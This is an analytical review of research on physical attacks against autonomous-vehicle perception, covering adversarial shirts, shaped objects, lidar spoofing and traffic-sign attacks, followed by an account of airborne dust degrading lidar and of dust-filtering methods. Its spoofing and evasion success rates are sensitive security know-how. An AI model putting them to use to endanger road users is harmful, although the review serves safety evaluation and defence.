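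The researchers then redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where a missed detection would matter. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points on average. They did the same with the adversarial T-shirt from 2020 and measured how often the simulated car hit the wearer.

| Speed | YOLOv3, original shirt | YOLOv3, redesigned | YOLOv5, original shirt | YOLOv5, redesigned |
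| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

When the older YOLOv2 was included, the average collision rate was 47% for the original shirt and 82% for the redesigned one. The original shirt caused more collisions at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect a person from farther away, where the pattern worked better.

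These rates are only a rough guide to the danger. The simulated car relied on camera detection without lidar as a backup, and the results don't include a collision rate for an ordinary shirt. On the other hand, the simulator removed detections at random, whereas real misses tend to come several in a row.

Newer end-to-end systems may have no separate tracker to catch such errors. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printable patches against several of them on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. For one system, DiffusionDrive, the share of plans that came too close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. But NAVSIM scores each short plan separately, so the test does not show whether the car would have corrected itself a moment later. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on real hardware in which the car's movements change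 what its sensors record next. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform for such tests that connects the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles.

### Two pedestrians dressed as a stop sign

Clothing can also cause a false detection. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt print designed to look like a red camellia to people but a stop sign to a detector. In tests on YOLOv5, the detector used to design it, the print produced a false stop sign detection in 33% of cases, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary picture of the flower.

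They then tested the print in CARLA, at a junction from which they had removed the stop sign. Either one pedestrian wore the whole print or two wore half each. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement with the car. A run counted as a success only if the car stopped completely while its software was reporting a stop sign. These are the numbers of successful runs out of ten:

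| Shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary flower picture | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain shirts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only one of the two walking pedestrians wore half of the pattern, the car stopped in two or three runs out of ten, depending on which half. The car stopped just as often when the pedestrian wore half of the ordinary flower picture instead.

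The size of the print was one limitation, because a single pedestrian did stop the car when the researchers enlarged the figure until the flower was as big as a real stop sign. The researchers think walking helped because it kept the print in view and made the car slow down earlier. The number of false detections does not explain why walking helped, since the software reported a stop sign about 26 times per run with the standing pair and 22 times with the walking pair.

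It is unclear how much the adversarial pattern itself added. If it worked no better than the ordinary flower, a result at least as favourable to it as five stops against three would still occur about one time in three. The difference between the walking pair and the single walker, five stops against none, would arise by chance only about 1.6% of the time. The junction may also have contributed, since the software reported a stop sign there about six times per run even with no pedestrians present.

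The car's software was SimLingo, which steers with the help of a language model. According to *SimLingo* (2025), the software uses only camera images, so the experiment did not test sensor fusion. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose it because, of the 27 driving systems they tried, it was the only one that stopped for stop signs and otherwise kept driving. Lidar might not have prevented the error, because it cannot read a sign, but a map of known stop signs might have if the software had checked it.

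In this failure, the car stopped needlessly, which could cause a rear-end collision or block a road, but it did not drive into a person it had missed. In an earlier clothing attack, published in 2023, Tong Wang and colleagues tried to cause that more dangerous result. They put an adversarial pattern on a simulated pedestrian to make Transfuser, which combines camera and lidar data, speed up and hit the person.

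Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues object that the pedestrian in that study stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which made the pattern look unrealistically large and kept it in view. That is a good reason not to expect the same success on a real street, but the position is still worth testing because a car most needs to detect people in its path. Their own result with single pedestrians does not refute the earlier attack, since they used different software and were trying to make the car stop.

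### Objects shaped to evade camera and lidar

Sensor fusion protects a car only if at least one sensor still detects obstacles correctly. Printed patterns barely affect lidar data, so in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of objects, which affects both camera and lidar.

Researchers computed shapes for three kinds of object, including a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or broken. On 100 recorded street scenes, the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware failed to detect the shapes more than 91% of the time. Shapes designed to evade one fusion system also evaded another about 75% of the time.

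The researchers also 3D-printed the objects, and a lidar on a real car missed one of them in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, the camera and lidar both missed a printed object at 85 to 90% of the 20 positions tested. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

This is strong evidence that combining camera and lidar does not guarantee detection, but much weaker evidence about clothing. The objects were rigid, while a coat changes shape as its wearer walks, and a person is taller than a traffic cone. The researchers also knew exactly how the software worked, and the collisions happened only in simulation.

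UCI's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that the research team told 31 companies about the weakness, and 19 replied that they were investigating. Attacks still succeeded 66% of the time against the best defence the team had tried. Outsiders can't easily tell how much has improved since then. Practitioners interviewed for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) said that companies use different criteria for security tests, so their results are difficult to compare.

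### False and erased lidar returns

An attacker can also interfere with the lidar instead of altering the object. In lidar spoofing, a laser outside the car sends light into the sensor, which records it as returns. This can add points for an object that does not exist or replace the points on a real one.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested spoofing on nine lidars from older and newer generations. They could draw any chosen shape in the point cloud of only one, an old Velodyne model, although earlier studies had assumed that attackers could do this. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Makers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make it much harder for an attacker to add a convincing object.

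Erasing objects was easier than creating fake ones because the false returns only had to replace the real ones, not form a shape. In one outdoor test, Apollo's detector stopped detecting five parked cars for more than ten seconds.

The researchers then simulated the effect on a car running Apollo as it approached a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. With three of the four lidars they modelled, the car crashed in all ten runs if the attack began early enough, but almost never if it began only after the car had come close. With the fourth lidar, which used fingerprinting, the car never crashed. The attack could still hide a vehicle from the detector up to 32% of the time with this lidar, but that was probably not often enough to defeat the tracker.

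The data a detector is trained on affects which kind of spoofing works best against it. Detectors trained on the public Lyft and nuScenes datasets could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so they were hard to blind but easy to fool with false points. Detectors trained on data from Waymo or Apollo had the opposite weakness. The confidence threshold involves a similar trade-off.

The same group later ran tests on a private road, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues), which was presented at a security conference in 2025. A person drove a car with a roof lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The team also had a new attack meant to overcome fingerprinting. The table shows the results at 60 km/h.

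| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: detected without attack | No fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |

With the reaction time and braking assumed in the 40 mph example, a car at 60 km/h needs about 28 m to stop. The attack on the lidar without fingerprinting therefore lasted long enough to cause a collision if the car had no other way to detect the pedestrian. The result for the other lidar is harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 m, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. The attack may have had no effect at that distance.

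To test whether spoofing would change the driving, the team used a small automated vehicle controlled by an older version of Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. During the attack, it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist.

This is direct evidence of a system-level failure, although the speed was low and the lidar was an older model. The vehicle used a form of class-free detection, which could not detect the mock car once its lidar points were gone.

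Sato, Suzuki and colleagues say that cameras and radar could reduce the danger, but they consider current sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) supports their doubts by describing an attack on a tactical vehicle that ran production software and had both cameras and lidar. Corrupting only the lidar data caused an emergency stop in one test, an abandoned mission in another and a collision with a real obstacle in a third. However, the attack needed malicious software already inside the lidar, which is much harder to arrange than an attack from the roadside. A robotaxi may also combine its sensors differently.

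Attackers can use mirrors as well as lasers to interfere with lidar. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors distorted the lidar data of a Kia Soul running Autoware, and the errors led to unsafe planning and control. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against such attacks.

Spoofing can also mislead a car about its own position, which many automated cars work out by matching lidar data to a map. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), Nagata, Koide and colleagues caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three common positioning methods. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) introduced a stronger attack and a defence that checks the lidar's position estimate against the vehicle's motion sensors.

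Before publishing the road tests, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues warned companies that develop highly automated cars with lidar. They acknowledge that Waymo and others may already have their own protection. They recommend stronger randomisation and fingerprinting, and software that recognises the unusual noise from an attack and lets the car slow down. Their group has since also worked on detecting spoofing (*From Lab to Road*, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025).

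### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign-recognition system. Later results suggest that such attacks seldom work across different cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding signs against four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

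The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two succeeded in all three runs, but both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the patterns on unfamiliar research detectors.

Three of the four cars turned out to remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute after it had gone, until they passed the place where it had been. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are *n* independent chances and the attack succeeds with probability *p* at each, then

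- the probability of hiding a real sign is *p*ⁿ
- the probability of creating a false sign is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, an attacker would hide a sign about 3% of the time, since all five attempts must succeed. The same attacker would create a false sign about 97% of the time, because that takes only one success.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that didn't remember stop signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car the attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' detectors and the research models probably mattered too. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. They approached each sign from about 50 m away at 5 mph, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect it, compared with less than four at 30 mph.

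These results are reassuring about attacks copied directly from research papers, but they provide little evidence about pedestrians. A car can store a stop sign's location because the sign does not move, but it cannot safely rely on the last detected location of a person, who may have moved since. The tests also measured whether the car displayed the right sign to its driver, not whether it braked. The researchers reported the failure to the maker of the affected car, which they do not name.

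### Simpler ways to stop a car

Someone who only wants to stop a driverless car can do it without an adversarial pattern. UCI recounts that in May 2021, ordinary traffic cones confused a Waymo taxi, which stopped and waited for roadside assistance. A person can also stand in front of the car. Both methods are easier than walking beside the car in matching shirts, which stopped a simulated car in only half of the runs.

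Making a car hit someone is different, because a car that detects a person or a cone in its path should brake. Adversarial clothing could keep the car from braking, but it would mainly endanger the wearer, so it is an unlikely weapon. Someone might still wear such a shirt as a joke or to avoid surveillance cameras, without thinking about cars.

Lidar spoofing is more worrying because the attacker could endanger someone else from the roadside. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues compare it with throwing rocks or shooting at a car, and argue that an attacker might prefer spoofing because it would damage the reputation of self-driving services. But their equipment was expensive and designed for straight, flat roads. An attacker would also have to overcome the cameras and radar of a car like Waymo's, and the road tests did not attempt this.

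## How airborne dust weakens and clutters the lidar signal

Airborne dust removes light from each lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. This loss, called extinction, can make a person disappear from the point cloud. Dust also scatters some light straight back to the sensor (backscatter), which can make empty air look like an obstacle.

### Light lost on the way out and back

In evenly spread dust, every metre removes the same share of the remaining light. To find the strength of a return, multiply its strength in clear air by

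exp(−2*aR*)

Here *R* is the distance to the person and *a* is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which dust removes light. The factor of 2 accounts for the light's round trip.

People usually describe dust by visibility, *V*. Meteorologists commonly define this as the distance at which the contrast between a dark object and the sky behind it falls to 2%. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02, it follows that

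*a* = 3.912/*V*

At 100 m visibility, *a* is 0.039 per metre, so about 4% of the light survives the round trip to a person 40 m away. If the person is wearing the black T-shirt fabric, the return is as weak as it would be from about 190 m away in clear air. If they are wearing one of the infrared-dark cotton prints instead, the return is as weak as one from the T-shirt fabric at about 780 m in clear air.

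The table gives results for other visibilities. The last two columns are calculated for a lidar that can detect the person 200 m away in clear air, using the same reaction time and braking as the 40 mph example.

| Visibility | Light surviving the round trip to 40 m | Maximum lidar range | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 73% | 123 m | 85 mph |
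| 500 m | 53% | 95 m | 74 mph |
| 200 m | 21% | 61 m | 58 mph |
| 100 m | 4% | 41 m | 46 mph |
| 50 m | 0.2% | 26 m | 36 mph |

These speeds are optimistic because the calculation assumes a dry road without loose sand and leaves out both the dust's own echoes and the number of points the software needs to recognise a person.

A more powerful laser does not help much in dust. Ten times the power would extend this lidar's range from 200 to about 630 m in clear air, but only from 41 to about 60 m at 100 m visibility. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) gives a simpler formula for the maximum range, ln(*S*)/(2*a*), where *S* is the ratio of reflected power to noise. The formula leaves out the weakening with distance that occurs even in clear air, but it also shows that doubling the dust density halves the range, while doubling the power at 100 m visibility adds at most 9 m.

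The calculation assumes that the dust is uniform and that it weakens laser light about as much as visible light. *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (2025), by researchers from the University of Bradford and Valeo, gives a separate formula for dust storms at 905 nm. At 100 m visibility, the formula gives an extinction coefficient of 0.0488 per metre, about a quarter higher than 3.912/*V*. With that value, only 2% of the light remains after the trip to the person and back, and the equivalent distance in clear air rises from 190 to about 280 m.

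The higher value comes from a calculation for quartz spheres with the same sizes as a standard test dust. Real grains are irregular, and their sizes vary with the soil they come from, so either value could be wrong for a particular storm. The exponential law has better support, at least in fog. In *Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance*, Zhan and Northrop (2021) compared a lidar's returns in a fog chamber with a visibility sensor's readings and found a correlation of 0.98.

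### Echoes from the dust itself

Extinction depends on the total amount of dust along the beam, wherever it is. Backscatter depends heavily on how close the dust is to the sensor. For a person at distance *R* and dust at a shorter distance *r*, the dust's echo divided by the person's is roughly

*q* · (*R*/*r*)² · exp(2*a*(*R* − *r*))

where *q* is the ratio there would be if both were at the same distance. Suppose that dust at 100 m visibility has a *q* of 0.004, a plausible value for ordinary cloth and a pulse lasting a few billionths of a second. With a person 40 m away, dust 5 m from the lidar then produces an echo about four times as strong as the person's. Dust 10 m away produces one only 0.7 times as strong.

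Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021) saw the same dependence on distance in garage tests, reported in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*. They tested two spinning lidars, an Ouster OS-1 and a Velodyne VLP-16, with clouds of flour, cement or calcium carbonate. In the recordings they show, the cloud was 6 m from the sensor, a car was at 16 m and a truck was at 40 m.

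The lidar detected both vehicles through thin dust but neither through dense dust. The echoes were strongest from the front of the cloud and weakened as the researchers moved the cloud away from the lidar. The researchers describe the density only as low or high, so their results cannot confirm the visibility calculation.

Dust can also look like an obstacle. Boss, the driverless car that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, mistook dust for an object during the race, according to *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* (Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues, 2022).

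In their own test, they raised dust with a leaf blower in front of a Velodyne VLP-16, in a scene with a person and trees. Dust made up only about 4.55% of all points in one recording, but even fewer stray points made objects disappear in the Apollo experiments. A dust cloud also forms a dense cluster that may lie directly in front of the car.

The dust points had intensities of 0 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 71% of them had an intensity of exactly 1. Dust close to the sensor can still send back more light than a person farther away. Its recorded intensity is probably low because many lidars correct intensity for distance, so a weak reflector like dust gets a low value even when it is close.

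Otsuki and colleagues observed both effects on a building site, where a vehicle raised a dense cloud of dust in front of cones and a mannequin. When they set the lidar to report only the strongest echo, nearby dust dominated the point cloud. The dust points had intensities of 1 or lower, while points on the cones and mannequin still had high intensities. Dust that looks dense therefore does not always hide a person, since the beam may still pass through gaps or thinner patches.

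### When a cloud looks solid and a person disappears

Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, measured the returning pulses of a commercial lidar in dust and found that the shape of those pulses predicted how the lidar behaved. When the lidar measured dust, it reported the leading edge of the cloud rather than random points within it, so the cloud can look like the front of a solid object to software.

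They describe the amount of dust by transmittance, the share of light that gets through:

- Dust began to affect the measurements when transmittance fell below 71 to 74%, although this varied a good deal with conditions.
- The lidar could still measure the distance to a target of low reflectivity at a transmittance of 6%.
- It could still measure the distance to a retroreflective target at 2%.

Transmittance normally describes light crossing the dust once. If that is the meaning here, and dust evenly filled the 40 m between a car and a person, the first effects would appear at a visibility of roughly 460 to 520 m, which most drivers would hardly consider dangerous.

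The two lower limits are harder to apply to traffic. A single-crossing transmittance of 6% leaves 0.36% of the light after the round trip. A person 40 m away would then return as little light as a person about 670 m away in clear air, well beyond the range of ordinary car lidars. The limit must therefore apply to shorter distances, a more sensitive lidar, or both.

Reflective clothing also seems to help less than its brightness suggests. A retroreflector can return thousands of times as much light as cloth, but here it lowered the required transmittance only from 6% to 2%, a ninefold drop in light over the round trip. This might be because the dust's own echo competes with the echo from the clothing.

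Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, found a limit closer to the one calculated for a car. According to the trade news site Mining Technology, they tested lasers made by Riegl and SICK, and both gave accurate distances to bright targets less than 25 m away until transmission fell to about 92.5% per metre. This corresponds to a visibility of about 50 m, at which the lidar in the table above has a range of 26 m. The lasers and targets were different, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the calculation is realistic.

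When airborne dust is too thin to look like a solid wall, the outcome varies from pulse to pulse. Goodin, Durst and colleagues (2013), in *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust*, tested two common types of lidar in the laboratory and outdoors. They found that the probability of a return from dust closely followed the cloud's optical depth, which is the extinction coefficient multiplied by the cloud's thickness. In a thin cloud, a few pulses produce dust points and the rest pass through to whatever is behind it.

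*Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) shows that even without dust, when a beam touches two surfaces, chance may determine which one a stationary lidar reports. A person behind moderate dust may therefore appear with holes that change from scan to scan, leaving the detector fewer points.

A lidar can also leave a return out of the point cloud even when it is strong enough to measure. Most lidars report no more than the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) used a lidar that records all the light it receives to measure how much this limit discards. They released artificial fog between the lidar and vehicles parked 10 to 20 m away, and collected 7,527 frames.

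When the fog weakened the vehicles' returns to between 40 and 70% of their normal strength, the real surface produced the strongest echo for only 26.4% of the rays aimed at the vehicles, and one of the three strongest for 65.8%. When the returns fell below 40% of normal strength, the real surface produced one of the three strongest echoes for only 34.9% of rays.

By comparison, a person 40 m away at 100 m visibility loses far more light than the 60% that defines this hardest category. The fog in the experiment was concentrated in front of the vehicles, however, so the amount of backscatter for a given loss could differ. The result also applies to artificial fog and one experimental lidar, and dust may behave differently. (Choosing a different echo can recover some hidden surfaces, but only if the lidar reports that echo.)

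### Mines and desert roads

Mines provide some of the best data on real dust because trucks there raise it all day. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 30,000 frames with six lidars for *LiDARDustX*, a dataset for conditions such as those in mining areas. More than 80% of the scenes contain dust. They labelled objects and individual points so that other researchers can measure how dust affects detection. Mines have different vehicles and road layouts from cities, so detection rates measured there would not apply directly to robotaxis.

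The evidence on desert storms on public roads relies more on calculation. The Bradford and Valeo team simulated a lidar facing a white car 23 m away, and the lidar lost points on the car at higher visibilities in dust than in fog. Their fog simulation agreed well with tests of real lidars, but they found no real dust experiment to compare with their dust simulation, and they present the dust result as a prediction.

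In Meteorological Technology International, David Locher of Arizona's transport department describes dust so thick that he had trouble seeing the end of his own truck's hood. Even at a visibility of 5 m, which is better than he describes, less than one part in a million of the lidar's light would survive the round trip to a person 10 m away. No plausible increase in laser power would make up for that loss. In such storms, the department advises drivers to pull over, switch off their lights and take their foot off the brake so that nobody follows them.

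Powder snow is a useful substitute for the dust a vehicle raises, since both hang in the air behind traffic on an otherwise clear road. Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Automotive LiDAR Performance in Arctic Conditions*, drove two test cars through northern Finland and Sweden for a week and a half. Swirling snow cut from 70 m to 25 m the distance at which they could reasonably recognise patterns in the lidar data. One lidar with no spinning parts had serious trouble, while an Ouster OS-1 worked well.

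### Dust compared with fog, rain and smoke

When particles are larger than the laser's wavelength, the amount of light they block depends mainly on their total cross-section. The same amount of material has ten times the total cross-section when its grains are a tenth as wide, so a small amount of fine dust can block more light than heavy rain.

| Particles | Typical diameter | Effect on a lidar pulse |
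| --- | --- | --- |
| Soot in smoke | 0.1 to 0.65 µm | Absorbs much of the light and returns relatively little |
| Fog | A few to tens of µm | Scatters light strongly, mostly forwards |
| Dust | Under 1 to about 80 µm | Scatters strongly, with more light going backwards than in fog |
| Rain | About 0.5 to 5 mm | Removes much less light than fog, with occasional echoes from single drops |

*Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) attributes fog's strong effect on lidar to droplets about the same size as the lidar's wavelength. Many fog droplets are several times larger than that, but fog still affects lidar much more than rain does because its droplets have a large total cross-section.

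At equal visibility, dust appears to be somewhat worse for lidar than fog. In the Bradford and Valeo formulas for 100 m visibility, dust has a 25% higher extinction coefficient than fog and sends back about 1.8 times as much light. Results from fog chambers may therefore underestimate the clutter in a dust storm.

Their formula for soot is less convincing. It predicts that the lidar would lose the white car completely at 120 µg of particles per cubic metre of air. This implies an extinction coefficient of about 0.11 and a visibility of only 34 m, yet cities with that much fine-particle pollution usually have visibility of several kilometres. The formula probably overstates the effect by a factor of about a hundred. Dense smoke close to a fire, however, can block a lidar.

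### Laser wavelength

Light with a longer wavelength passes more easily through particles that are small compared with the wavelength, such as those in thin haze and smoke, so lidars at 1,550 nm should work better in these conditions than those at 905 nm. This advantage disappears when the particles are much larger than both wavelengths, as in thick fog or coarse dust.

Water absorbs over 100 times as much light at 1,550 nm as at 905 nm, so the shorter wavelength works better in wet weather. The 2021 survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* reports that 905 nm lidar reaches twice as far as 1,550 nm lidar in rain of 25 mm an hour, and 60% further in fog with visibility below 500 m. Tests described in TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* suggest that snow also affects 1,550 nm lidars more.

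Dry dust contains little water, so these results have little bearing on deserts. The main remaining advantage of 1,550 nm is that eye-safety rules allow more laser power, since the front of the eye absorbs most of this light before it reaches the retina. In thick dust, though, extra power adds only a few metres of range.

### Continuous-wave lidar

Most car lidars send pulses, but some send a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls. By the time a return arrives, the frequency of the outgoing beam has changed, and the lidar uses the difference to calculate the distance. It also uses the return to measure how fast the surface is approaching or moving away.

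*AevaScenes* (2026) describes this kind of lidar as more robust to fog and reports minimal degradation. The data come from six lidars made by Aeva, which sells the technology, so the claim needs an independent test, ideally in dust as well.

There is a plausible physical reason why continuous-wave lidar would handle nearby dust better than pulsed lidar. Piggott, Jiang and colleagues at Waymo built a continuous-wave lidar and measured returns from a target at 8 and 15 m (*Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles*, 2025). In clear air, the strength of the return depended on the width of the beam at the target, not the distance. As long as the beam stays narrow, the echo from nearby dust is therefore not strengthened by the factor of (*R*/*r*)² that applies with a pulsed lidar. Everything else being equal, the dust 5 m away in the earlier example would produce an echo about 6% as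 strong as the person's, instead of four times as strong.

Continuous-wave lidar still loses light to the dust on the way out and on the way back. Piggott and colleagues also point out that the basic version cannot reliably separate several returns from one beam, which occur when the beam passes through something partly transparent, such as road spray. Dust in front of a person causes the same problem. More complicated signals can solve it but require more computing and specialised chips.

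### Dirt on the sensor window

Dust that settles on the lidar's window keeps weakening the signal after the air has cleared. If a film lets through a share *T* of the light, the return signal falls to *T*² of its normal strength, because the light crosses the window twice. The maximum range in clear air then falls to *T* times its normal value, so a film that blocks half the light halves the range.

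Mud weakens the signal too. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* (2023), researchers spread mud on a lidar's cover, using a front lidar from an off-road fleet as their model, and placed a target 5 m away. The mud reduced the intensity of the returns and the number of points. If a uniform film cut the intensity by 95%, a lidar with a range of 200 m would reach only about 45 m.

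On salted winter roads, dirt and salt on the sensor windows affected all the lidars that Kutila and colleagues tested. An older model, the Ibeo Lux, lost less than 5% of its maximum range, which they attribute to its ability to record three echoes per pulse. Recording several echoes helps when the dirt produces an echo but still lets enough light through, but not when mud covers the window completely.

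Waymo and Valeo have fitted cleaning systems to lidars. Son, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how well such cleaning works in *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*. They sprayed several dusts, including kaolin clay and Portland cement, onto a lidar window, then washed it with a one-second jet of water followed by a one-second blast of air. The amount of dirt left after cleaning depended most on the type of dirt, then on its concentration, and then on whether it had dried.

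## Removing dust from the lidar data without removing people

Software has to remove lidar echoes from airborne dust, since washing the sensor's window doesn't affect them. The car may brake for a dust cloud if the filter leaves too many of these echoes, but a filter that deletes too much can remove a pedestrian. The best filters find well over 90% of dust points, but most tests count points or patches of ground, not people, so they provide little evidence of how often filters remove pedestrians.

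### How dust differs from solid objects

Dust usually sends back weak echoes. In leaf-blower recordings by Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues, dust points had intensities from 0 to 10, while almost 88% of the other points had intensities above 8. The remaining 12% or so, including part of the ground, overlapped with the dust in intensity.

Dust points also scatter through a volume instead of lying on a surface. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a robot for tunnels and mines that mistook dust for a wall. Its developers noticed that the distances measured by each rotating laser varied much less along real walls than in dust, and they used this difference to filter the points. Scattered points can still be tightly packed, however. The *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) describes false points from bad weather as dense,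 weak, close to the sensor and short-lived.

Dust points are short-lived because a cloud changes shape between scans, which helps distinguish them from points on a person. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves only 14 cm in a tenth of a second and keeps roughly the same outline.

A pulse that passes through dust can produce one echo from the dust cloud and another from the object behind it, while a solid surface normally produces only one. Autoware's *dual_return_outlier_filter* uses these double echoes to remove fog and rain, but according to its documentation, leaves and plastic nets produce them too. The documentation also lists the filter as still under development and not yet recommended for use.

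### Choosing which echo to keep

Many lidars let users choose the nearest echo of each pulse (first return), the brightest (strongest return) or the farthest (last return). First return is a poor choice in dust because the cloud is usually nearer than the object. Strongest return fails when nearby dust reflects more light than the object. Otsuki and colleagues found that, on a building site, last return preserved the ground and the objects behind the dust better than strongest return did.

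Keeping only the last return can remove points at the edges of a person. The example lidar from earlier puts about seven columns of points on an adult 40 m away. If the beams in the two outer columns also touch a wall behind the person, and the lidar can separate the two echoes, it reports the wall. The person then appears five columns wide, and a thin arm may disappear. If the dust is so thick that nothing behind it produces an echo, the last return still comes from the dust.

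The tunnel robot kept both the strongest and the last return, so the walls behind the dust stayed in the data. *Multi-Echo Denoising in Adverse Weather* (2023) proposes software that picks the object's echo for each pulse. This can recover surfaces that would stay missing if the software only deleted points. The method works only if the lidar reports the right echo. In the fog tests by Ikeda and colleagues, the three strongest echoes did not include the real surface for about 65% of the worst-affected rays.

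### Filters based on neighbours and intensity

Most conventional filters look at how many neighbours a point has, how strong its echo is, or both:

- Statistical outlier removal (SOR) calculates each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours. It deletes the point if this average is above *μ* + *βσ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the averages across the scan and *β* is a constant.
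- Radius outlier removal (ROR) counts the points within a fixed radius and deletes the point if there are too few.
- Dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR) makes the radius grow with distance, because lidar points lie further apart on distant objects.
- Low-intensity outlier removal (LIOR) keeps every point above an intensity threshold and applies ROR to the rest.
- Low-intensity dynamic radius outlier removal (LIDROR) does the same with DROR.

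A fixed radius is dangerous for distant people. Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues set LIOR to require six points within 4.4 cm. With the example lidar, points on a person 40 m away are at least 7 cm apart, so LIOR would delete every point on that person whose intensity was below the threshold. In their recordings, LIOR deleted low-intensity points from real objects beyond about 15 m. They developed LIDROR to solve this problem.

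The paper reports a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.7% for LIDROR, and concludes that it removes dust without sacrificing the surroundings. But these scores don't fit the paper's definitions. Dust made up only about 4 or 5% of the points, so a filter with those scores for dust would have classified more than 99% of all points correctly, whereas the reported accuracy is 95.5%.

The numbers do fit if the scores describe how well the filter kept real points. In that case, LIDROR deleted about 4% of the real points and LIOR about 10%. Real points so outnumbered dust points that roughly half of the points LIDROR deleted were real. A filter that deleted nothing would have been about as accurate as LIDROR.

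Both filters were also slow, at 0.38 seconds for LIOR and 0.41 for LIDROR. A car at 40 mph travels about 7 m in that time. The researchers ran them in MATLAB on a laptop processor, so an optimised version should be much faster.

The fixed intensity threshold is another weakness, since the amount of dust changes from minute to minute. According to *LIORNet* (2026), some newer snow filters adapt their thresholds to the conditions, while LIOR and LIDROR for dust use fixed ones. In *IDSOR*, Yan and Bengtsson (2026) adjust the threshold to the typical pattern of weather echoes at each distance. Their filter achieved precision and recall above 90% on a winter driving dataset, but dust would need separate measurements.

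### Learned classifiers

A neural network can weigh all these cues together. For *Airborne Particle Classification in LiDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning*, Stanislas, Nubert and colleagues (2019) recorded 16,247 scans of 19 outdoor scenes with dust or fog, some including people. They trained one network to classify 20 cm cubes of space and another to classify individual points, then tested both on eight scenes kept out of training.

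When the point network used only positions, 65% of the points it classified as dust or fog were correctly labelled. Adding information from both echoes raised this to 94%, and the network found 95% of all dust and fog points.

The team also measured the effect on obstacle detection, which matters more for driving. They divided the ground into squares 40 cm wide and marked a square as occupied if it contained points more than 2 m high or points that differed in height by more than 30 cm. The point network prevented 96% of false obstacle squares and removed 0.4% of real ones. The cube network prevented 89% and removed 0.1%.

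These results are encouraging, but they don't show that people stayed in the data. Suppose real obstacles, mostly walls and trees, occupy 500 squares in a scene, and a person fills two of them. A filter that deleted only the person, in every scan, would remove just 0.4% of those squares.

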